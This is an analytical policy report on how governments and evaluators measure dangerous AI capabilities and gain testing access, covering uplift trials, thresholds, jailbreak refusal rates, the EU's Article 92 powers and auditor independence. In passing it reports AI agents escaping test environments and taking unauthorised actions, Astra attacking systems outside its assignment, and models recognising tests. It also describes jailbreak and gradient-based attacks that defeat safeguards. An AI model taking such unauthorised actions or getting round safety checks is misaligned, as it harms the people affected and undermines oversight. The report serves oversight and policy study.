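The most direct way to measure how much a model adds, often called *uplift*, is to give the model to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers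 that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble *reverse genetics*, the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble two pieces of DNA and use the cells to produce a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no scientific instructions. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

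Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show which group did better. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with models and 18.8% without. At the 6.6% success rate without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a clear difference is weak evidence that models don't help.

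Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and all but one were reached by a larger share of the group with models than of the group without. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because laboratory work depends on skills that are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

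After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

This interval is very wide for a regulator. If 10 attempts would succeed without language models, and the factor applied to whole attempts, the central estimate would be 14 successes, with an interval from 7 to 26. An official couldn't tell whether to expect three fewer successes or 16 more. The upper end is still useful, because it makes a tenfold increase from mid-2025 models look unlikely.

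The factor measured for one laboratory task may not apply to a whole attempt. If models helped only with the laboratory stage, the chance of overall success would rise by the same factor, 1.42, however small it was to begin with. If they helped equally with three independent stages, the factor would be 1.42³, or about 2.9. There was no sign of this compounding within the laboratory in the trial, where the estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32.

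### Why the result may not hold for later models

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Errors with DNA sequences were a serious obstacle in the trial, and newer tools built for biology make fewer of them. Users are also becoming more skilled. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although unhealthy cells can be easier to diagnose from a photograph than from a beginner's description.

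But participants in the trial also had an easier task than an attacker would, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or hide what they were doing. Controls on materials have gaps, however. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard University, the American rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA don't bind the whole private market.

A second trial suggests that models help much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The two trials measured different things, so 4.16 and 1.42 aren't directly comparable, but the gap supports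 Hong and colleagues' view that good answers on a computer don't easily become results in the laboratory.

Zhang also reports that models working alone often did better than novices using them. The novices therefore partly limited what the models achieved, and that limit could shrink as models take over more of the planning.

Better benchmark scores alone don't show that the gap between how models score and how much they help novices in the laboratory has shrunk. GPT-6 Astra scored 56% on the harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test, on which experts averaged 22%, according to OpenAI. But o3, one of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, had scored twice the expert average, and the novices who could use it gained little. Another laboratory trial would be much better evidence than another benchmark, but nobody appears to have published one with 2026 models.

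### What it means to cross a threshold

Developers set *capability thresholds* in advance and apply stricter safeguards when a model reaches one or when they can't show that it hasn't. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop weapons. The laboratory trial, which included Opus 4, doesn't show that this precaution was a mistake, because its results are compatible with more than a doubling of success.

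OpenAI classes Astra as "High" for biology, which means that it might give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. Astra exceeded the company's indicative thresholds on three of four tests. On one of those three, it answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the threshold of 80%, but OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90%. Counting refusals this way sensibly avoids underestimating a model that has learned to refuse, but it means the "High" label reflects caution as much as demonstrated ability.

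#### Astra and hacking

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for hacking. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, but did not publish the results then. On 18 August it referred to "preliminary evidence" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and on 1 September it confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* (2026).

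A model is Critical if it can find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

The published evidence varies in quality. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI thinks that memorisation may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used another published flaw that it had memorised. Astra also did much better than its predecessor on a second set of 20 flaws, which it could not have memorised because they were all disclosed after its training data ended.

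Better evidence comes from attacks on real software that OpenAI's experts supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the usual defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an account with few privileges.

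Irregular, which tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, partly confirmed this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor. Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. In the browser challenge, Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over an ordinary installation.

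Outsiders have therefore confirmed that Astra finds and exploits serious unknown flaws, but not that it can do so in *many* hardened systems. OpenAI gives detailed examples from one browser and one operating system, which it did not name because users may not have installed the fixes yet. The designation seems to rest on a cautious reading of the definition. The failures in Irregular's tests don't show that the designation is wrong, because a test score is only a lower bound on capability.

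#### Anthropic and biological weapons

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons separate known weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic later released Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model with the same protections.

The system card, available as *Claude Fable 5*, describes the judgement on CB-2 as much less clear for the more capable Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It acknowledges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

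The answer depends partly on the threshold's wording. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" well-resourced groups, but now covers one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. But a model that can significantly help these groups would seem to meet the old wording and may not meet the new one. An official who reads that a model is "below CB-2" should check which version the company used.

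In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that a later model probably hadn't reached CB-2, but they had only the public evidence. Much of that evidence was the opinion of experts, possibly fewer than ten, three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times as many resources as the model, so more resources might have raised its score. Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological assessment. The review therefore shows that the company's conclusion is reasonable given what it published, but doesn't confirm it.

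### A network with nobody defending it

AISI's hacking tests show how much a successful attack in a simulation can differ from a successful attack in practice. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

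AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had gained access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The simulation had no staff looking for intruders and none of the usual defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

An invented example shows how much detection could matter. Suppose a model completes an undefended 32-step attack 30% of the time, and a real defender has a 5% chance of catching it at each step. The model then has a 0.95³², or 19%, chance of getting through every step unnoticed, which lowers its chance of success to about 6%. If the defender has a 10% chance of catching it at each step, its chance of success falls to about 1%. A model that was harder to detect would succeed more often, and a good security team could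 stop the attack sooner.

A 6% chance of success is still serious when an attacker can easily make many attempts. An attacker who tried 1,000 such networks would break into about 60. To estimate the harm, a regulator would need to know how many networks are as weakly defended as the simulated one. That number doesn't depend on the model and is one for a national cybersecurity agency to estimate.

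### What a refusal rate means

Developers often measure safeguards by how often a model refuses harmful requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, compared with 59% for its predecessor. This doesn't mean the safeguards stop 91.5% of attackers.

If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who needed a single answer would have a 59% chance of getting it within ten attempts. An attacker who needed ten different answers would need about 118 requests on average, which would give the developer many chances to notice and close the account. OpenAI relies on similar reasoning for biology, where it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. But assuming independence favors the developer, because an attacker who finds a trick that works can use it again.

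Participants in experiments have found safeguards fairly easy to get past. In Zhang's trial, 89.6% reported little difficulty obtaining information relevant to dangerous uses. These self-reports don't show that participants got everything an attacker would need, but they are a good reason to test safeguards with ordinary users as well as specialists.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, while the harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. To refuse all such requests, a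 model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in email filters.

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so a test of the underlying capability would give both the same score, but the risk from releasing them is different. Similarly, Astra with restricted access to its hacking abilities may cause less harm than a weaker model that anyone can use for anything.

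The opposing argument is that some capabilities are dangerous in most settings once they are widely available. If a model has 100 million users and one in a million wants to cause mass casualties, 100 such people have access to it. The developer can't reliably distinguish them from students, and if it publishes the weights, it can't withdraw the model from them. A model can also cause harm without a malicious user, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI now treats unauthorised actions by a model as a separate route to harm and requires safeguards against them both during development and after release.

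Which side is right depends partly on how quickly defenders can respond. In hacking, defenders can use the same model as attackers. After Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, it wrote reports and fixes for the flaws, and OpenAI passed these on to the software's maintainers. Giving defenders early access can therefore reduce the harm from a later wide release. Sceptics have also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and launched without causing a catastrophe, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, though OpenAI's safeguards or a lack of interested attackers could also explain why no catastrophe followed.

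A software update can reach millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine takes months at best, and the Belfer Center judges that outbreak detection in the United States is still too reactive. The case for controlling the model is therefore stronger for a capability that would let novices make a pathogen than for hacking. But the evidence that current models have that capability is much weaker than the evidence that they can hack, since testers can watch a model break into a real system. No one can ethically run the equivalent test with a dangerous virus, so regulators will have to judge the risk from tests with harmless substitutes, such as the one in Hong and colleagues' trial.

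## What can a government test for itself?

A government can test some models without anyone's permission. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B, officials can download the model, run it on their own computers and retrain it. They still lack the training data and the developer's test records, but the developer can't limit how long they test the model or see what they ask it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their leading models. A government needs the company's consent or a legal power to test those models before release, or to do more with them than an ordinary customer can.

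### What each kind of access lets a tester find

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what testers can do with each kind of access. The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software testing, and the paper adds "outside-the-box" for information about how a system was developed and used.

| Kind of access | What the tester gets | What the tester can do with it |
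|---|---|---|
| Black-box | the model's answers to the tester's inputs | ask test questions and try to defeat the safeguards |
| Grey-box | some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | use those probabilities to guide attacks |
| White-box | weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | make stronger attacks, study the internals, look for hidden abilities |
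| Outside-the-box | documents, source code, training data, internal test results, help from staff | check the developer's methods and test what the developer overlooked |

With black-box access, a tester often can't tell why a harmful request failed. The model may not know the answer, it may know but refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. The difference matters because someone who steals the weights gets the model without the filter. Retraining can help distinguish the first two cases. Casper and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. If a model still can't answer after such training, it probably lacks the knowledge.

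Access to a model's word probabilities can save a tester a lot of work. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of giving a particular harmful answer. To estimate that chance to within about 20%, a black-box tester would need to see the answer about 25 times, which takes roughly 250,000 attempts. A tester with access to the probabilities can calculate the chance in one step by multiplying the probabilities of each successive word in the answer. This only works for an answer whose wording the tester has specified in advance, and it is harder with models that reason at length before they answer.

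White-box testers can also use *gradients*, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output, to work towards a prompt that defeats the safeguards. A black-box tester has to guess. According to Casper and colleagues, people developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 in this way on an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. A black-box tester can therefore get some of the benefits of deeper access, but can't count on an attack that works on an open model also working on a closed one.

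*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it works the same way for any model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last point is too optimistic for models that can recognise a test. But the most successful tool in the AuditBench experiment needed no access to the model's internals, which is a good reason not to assume that deeper access always reveals more.

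#### Information and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate matters. Full access to the weights is of little use to a team that has three days and doesn't know which tests the developer has already run. They propose three levels:

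| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | black-box | minimal | a minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | grey-box | substantial | a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | white-box | comprehensive | a step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The levels are meant to clarify the European Code of Practice, under which signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code doesn't specify what that is. Charnock and colleagues think all three levels correspond to standards recognised in the code. If they are right, a company could argue that black-box access is enough.

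Researchers also define the labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary retraining on the tester's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues don't. An official negotiating with a company should therefore list the operations the testers need instead of asking for "grey-box access".

#### Keeping the model secure

Companies worry that deeper access could let trade secrets or the model itself leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting testers run their analyses through a remote interface that doesn't allow them to copy the model's weights, or in a secure room at the company. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. They also argue that a developer's own staff may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because competitors regularly try to hire those staff.

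Nobody has yet built a remote interface that is both secure and flexible enough for every test. For the most capable models, testing at the developer's site is probably better for now, because a government office that held a copy of the weights would be an attractive target for spies.

### The Commission's power to test

The European Commission can compel a developer to open a model for testing. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the current text of that provision of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

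- to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information the Commission has formally requested is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

The office can use the compliance ground for any general-purpose model, but it has to ask for information first. The systemic-risk ground applies only to models with systemic risk, but it doesn't require an earlier information request, and the words "in particular" mean that the office needn't wait for an alert. This makes it the quicker route if officials suspect that a leading model is dangerous.

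The procedure has the following steps:

1. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It doesn't need the board's agreement.
2. The office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.
3. The Commission requests access, stating the legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline and the possible fines.
4. The office tests the model, or independent experts do so on the Commission's behalf.

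A provider that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that gives a misleading answer to an information request.

#### What the Commission can ask for

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code is an odd example to single out, because what a language model can do depends mostly on its weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can now request:

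- access through APIs;
- internal access;
- source code;
- model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during interaction with the model.

The access may match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. It must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and the Commission must specify the means, conditions and deadline in its decision. The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how fast the model must respond. Providers may not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation.

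The text doesn't specify whether access to the weights includes a copy, so the Commission could presumably examine them on the company's premises.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of its tests, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supports this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. He argues that a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. But if the tests run on the provider's servers, officials have to inspect those servers or take the provider's word that logging is off. Without logs, the provider also has less evidence to investigate with if someone on the testing team leaks a secret.

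#### What changed from the draft

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, quotes it at length, and Uuk's comments cover other parts.

| Subject | Draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | the Commission may require the provider to "disable and remove" it | the Commission may require the provider to disable it |
| Experts' interests | no duty to declare them | each expert must declare them |
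| Provider's time to answer preliminary findings | at least 14 days | at least 21 days |
| Minimum length of an evaluation | none | none |
| Duty to publish the findings | none | none |

The final text also states that the Commission may go beyond employee-level access, whereas the draft simply listed that access last. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had wanted the Commission to drop the reference to employees because employees' access differs from company to company.

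Uuk also asked for an explicit right to test the model both before and after the developer applies safeguards. The final regulation doesn't mention this. If a company's own researchers use a version without safeguards, the Commission can probably request it as part of employee-level access. It is less clear whether a company without such a version would have to create one.

A more serious weakness is that the Commission has no duty to publish its results. It could evaluate a model, find problems and settle them with the company without outside scientists ever learning what the tests showed. Uuk proposed publishing summaries without trade secrets, which seems a reasonable compromise.

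#### Can the Commission test before release?

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can evaluate models before release, but this is disputed. Some legal experts think the AI Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the press that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing unless a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

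In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market if the provider appears to have broken the Act. This suggests that the Commission expects to act before some releases, but the courts haven't settled whether it can. Even if it can, the office would have to consult the board and give the provider time to arrange access, so it would struggle to finish testing before a launch planned for the following week.

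#### Has an evaluation begun?

No evaluation under Article 92 appears to have become public by early December 2026. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The spokesperson's statement covers only these two companies, so it doesn't rule out a confidential evaluation of another company's model.

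If the replies are insufficient, the AI Office could test the models itself, as Mondaq notes. But the Commission could also pursue a fine based on documents alone. For past incidents, the companies' logs are probably better evidence than a new test.

### How Europe got access to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. The company gave access only to vetted organisations, so they could find and repair flaws before criminals could exploit them. AISI was among the first organisations outside the United States to test the model.

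The European Commission took much longer. By May, when The Decoder published *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. OpenAI had meanwhile offered its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked. The Commission welcomed the offer but hadn't decided whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA or another department would use the model. Its spokesperson gave no details of how it would keep the model secure. The delays were therefore partly due to the Commission, which wasn't fully prepared to receive a model.

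In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of negotiations over the type and scope of access. The White House complicated the negotiations by restricting foreign access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. It later eased the restrictions, but whether foreign institutions could use Mythos remained unclear for some time.

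On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. That was three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA will not get. Bloomberg reports, citing one unnamed person, that AISI didn't get version 5.1 either.

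ENISA got access through an agreement with Anthropic, and it doesn't enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office does, but it had no power to make Anthropic open the model until 2 August. ENISA had access within six weeks of that date. The new power may have made Anthropic more willing to agree, but the timing alone doesn't show this, because the talks had been under way since May and the American restrictions had also eased.

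Article 92 might not have produced faster access. Anthropic could have argued that a model available only to vetted partners wasn't on the EU market. A Commission decision also wouldn't have lifted an American restriction, so the company might have been unable to comply with both the Commission and the US government.

### What governments get by asking

British and American testers rely on companies' cooperation. This has worked well for Britain so far. AISI had tested Mythos by May, when the Commission was still negotiating, and later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A willing company can give an institute it trusts access to a model within days, whereas a regulator has to follow a legal procedure that the company can challenge.

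| | UK AI Security Institute | US government's testing centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | company's consent | company's consent | company's consent or a Commission decision |
| If the company refuses | no legal remedy at present | no legal remedy at present | possible fine |
| Publication of findings | publishes many of its results | has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press | no duty to publish evaluations |

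A company that cooperates voluntarily can still decide which version testers examine, for how long and in how much depth. If the report about Mythos 5.1 is right, even an institute with a strong reputation can lose access from one version to the next. Its earlier results are then a poor guide to the newer model.

Dependence on goodwill may also affect what testers are willing to report. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the private evaluator METR, told Axios that when companies cooperate voluntarily with outside testers, "you have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). A public institute without legal powers has a similar incentive. There is no sign that this has kept AISI from reporting unwelcome results, and it did report Astra's attacks on systems outside its assignment, but outsiders can't know whether it has softened or withheld other findings.

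The American government has shown that it can restrict foreigners' access to a model, but its testing centre depends on companies' consent for access. The centre has stopped publishing, so people outside government learn little from whatever access it gets. A company's report may describe the tests, but the company chooses which results to include.

### Time, staff and money

Axios reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days instead of weeks with a new model. Many also had to share one interface with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Most of the people quoted work for private organisations, but government testers face similar limits. AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

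Usage limits can make a test too slow to be useful, even when the tester has enough money. AISI allows up to 50 million tokens for an attempt at its hacking tasks, and METR makes about 1,000 runs per model. Suppose a company's interface handles two million tokens a minute. An attempt that uses the whole budget then takes 25 minutes, and 1,000 of them take more than 17 days. If four testers share the interface equally, each needs about 69 days.

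A tester with only five days and a quarter of the capacity would complete 72 full-length attempts. If the model behaved well in all of them, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 4%, compared with 0.3% after 1,000 attempts. Real attempts often finish early, so the tester would usually complete more of them and get a somewhat lower bound. At AISI's average of about $10 an attempt, all 1,000 would cost only about $10,000. The Commission's right to set minimum technical requirements is therefore more valuable than it may seem, because time and capacity limit this testing more than money does.

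Charnock and colleagues warn that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build their own harness or repeat failed tests. But longer evaluations can delay a release, and the developer may change the model during the 20 days, so that customers get a different version from the one tested. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argues that harm can already occur during training and internal tests. Starting earlier would give testers more time and might catch such problems, but governments would then need access to unfinished models, which companies guard most closely.

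#### The cost of good tests

Some tests are expensive to prepare. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a responsible test of whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10% to 20% of the American centre's annual budget of $10 million. The set would lose its value once the software makers fixed the flaws. The British institute can afford such a test more easily because its budget is much larger.

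#### Who does the testing?

The Commission can draw on its scientific panel. Arab48 reports that Henna Virkkunen cited the panel's advice when she argued that the EU has sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. The panel can't replace a full-time testing team, because most of its members are academics with other jobs. But the implementing regulation lets the Commission appoint panel members directly as evaluators and keep a standing list of other experts, so it doesn't have to start a new search for every model.

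People who are both skilled and independent may be harder to find. Those who know most about testing leading models often work for the companies that make them, or depend on those companies for access, computing power or research funding. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months, but a recent contract doesn't automatically exclude anyone. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency is stricter and restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years.

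Uuk would let evaluators come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because qualified candidates are scarce, and apply stricter rules after that. This is sensible, since excluding everyone with recent experience would leave the AI Office with few people able to use the access it can now demand. He also wants to bar evaluators from working for a provider for 12 months after their appointment ends. The implementing regulation has no such bar, so an expert can evaluate a company's model and then take a job there.

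## Can independent evaluators supply what regulators lack?

A public body short of testers can rely on private organisations that already employ them. California has passed two laws on such evaluators, and nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Outsiders also bring different methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that leading developers set up, describes "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders typically examine a safety claim with methods they choose.

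The developer, however, usually chooses the evaluator, decides what it may see and often pays it. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften bad news. In rough terms, softening a report pays when:

r × V > c × P

If an honest but unfavourable report has a 50% chance of losing a client whose future business is worth $4 million, honesty costs the evaluator $2 million on average. If softening the report has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the evaluator $10 million, softening costs only $500,000 on average. Many evaluators would report honestly anyway, but a regulator who receives a favourable report can't tell whether its evaluator did.

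### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in a two-year field experiment, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

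The experiment covered 473 plants. About half carried on as before, and the other half got a new system:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

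Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the solid matter in smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

The plants with the new auditors also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile of emissions to about the 42nd. The effect on pollution was much smaller than the effect on honesty. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

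### What carries over to AI

Central payment is the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge developers a levy and pay evaluators from it. If each evaluator cost $500,000 a year, six would cost $3 million, a small expense for a leading developer.

Random assignment is harder for AI, because evaluators are few and specialised. A team that studies models' internals can't replace one that tests models on virology. A regulator could still choose an evaluator from a shortlist for each subject, or make developers change evaluators every few years.

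Repeat checks would be much less useful for AI evaluations than for pollution readings. A pollution reading has an agreed unit and a legal limit, and a second engineer with the same instrument should get nearly the same number. Two competent teams can get very different scores from one AI model, as happened with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, so a discrepancy wouldn't show that either team was dishonest. Checks would work better on recorded facts, such as how many runs the evaluators made, which version they tested and whether the safeguards were on. A second team could also reread a random sample of the transcripts behind a report. That would catch an evaluator who misreported a test, but not one who deliberately chose an easy test.

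An AI evaluator also has more at stake than its fee. Even with central payment, it needs the developer's permission to see the next model, so r × V doesn't fall to zero. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes this criticism of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. He also objects that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. His tone is polemical, and some of these gaps would be easy to close with better drafting. But no conflict-of-interest policy can remove the problem of future access while access remains a favour. That would take a legal right to see the next model.

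### How much an audit can promise

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for outside verification, defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would do both with deep, secure access to non-public information. They would examine the whole company, including its use of unreleased models.

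Audits differ a great deal in how much they can establish, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors do | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | audit a particular system in a limited time, relying heavily on what the company tells them | yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | see more non-public information, take less on trust and look at risks across the company | a near-term goal for the leading developers |
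| AAL-3 | examine the full range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | no |
| AAL-4 | verify continuously, and can rule out significant deception by the company | no |

Depending on the level, access could extend to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

Audits at the two levels auditors can reach today still depend partly on the company's honesty. They should be good at finding mistakes that an honest company has overlooked but much worse at catching a company that hides things, and regulators would want help with both.

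Audits also go out of date. In the proposal, each finding states the conditions under which it holds and lapses when those conditions are no longer met. AISI counts new third-party agent frameworks among the developments that can alter a model's capabilities after release, so a finding can lapse even if the developer has changed nothing.

The people behind the proposal have an interest in its adoption. The lead author, Miles Brundage, heads an institute that promotes AI auditing, and several co-authors work for evaluators that would get more business. But they also declared the two best kinds of audit impossible for now, which they probably wouldn't have done if they only wanted to sell audits.

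### Scoring the evaluators

The European AI Office is trying to decide whose evaluations deserve weight. On 15 July 2026 it presented draft requirements for outside evaluators to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October. The office wants to score evaluators on two things:

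- *qualification*, meaning knowledge of the subject and skill in testing for systemic risk;
- *independence*, meaning freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

Participants asked for clearer criteria, including for financial and management independence. The office describes its position as provisional.

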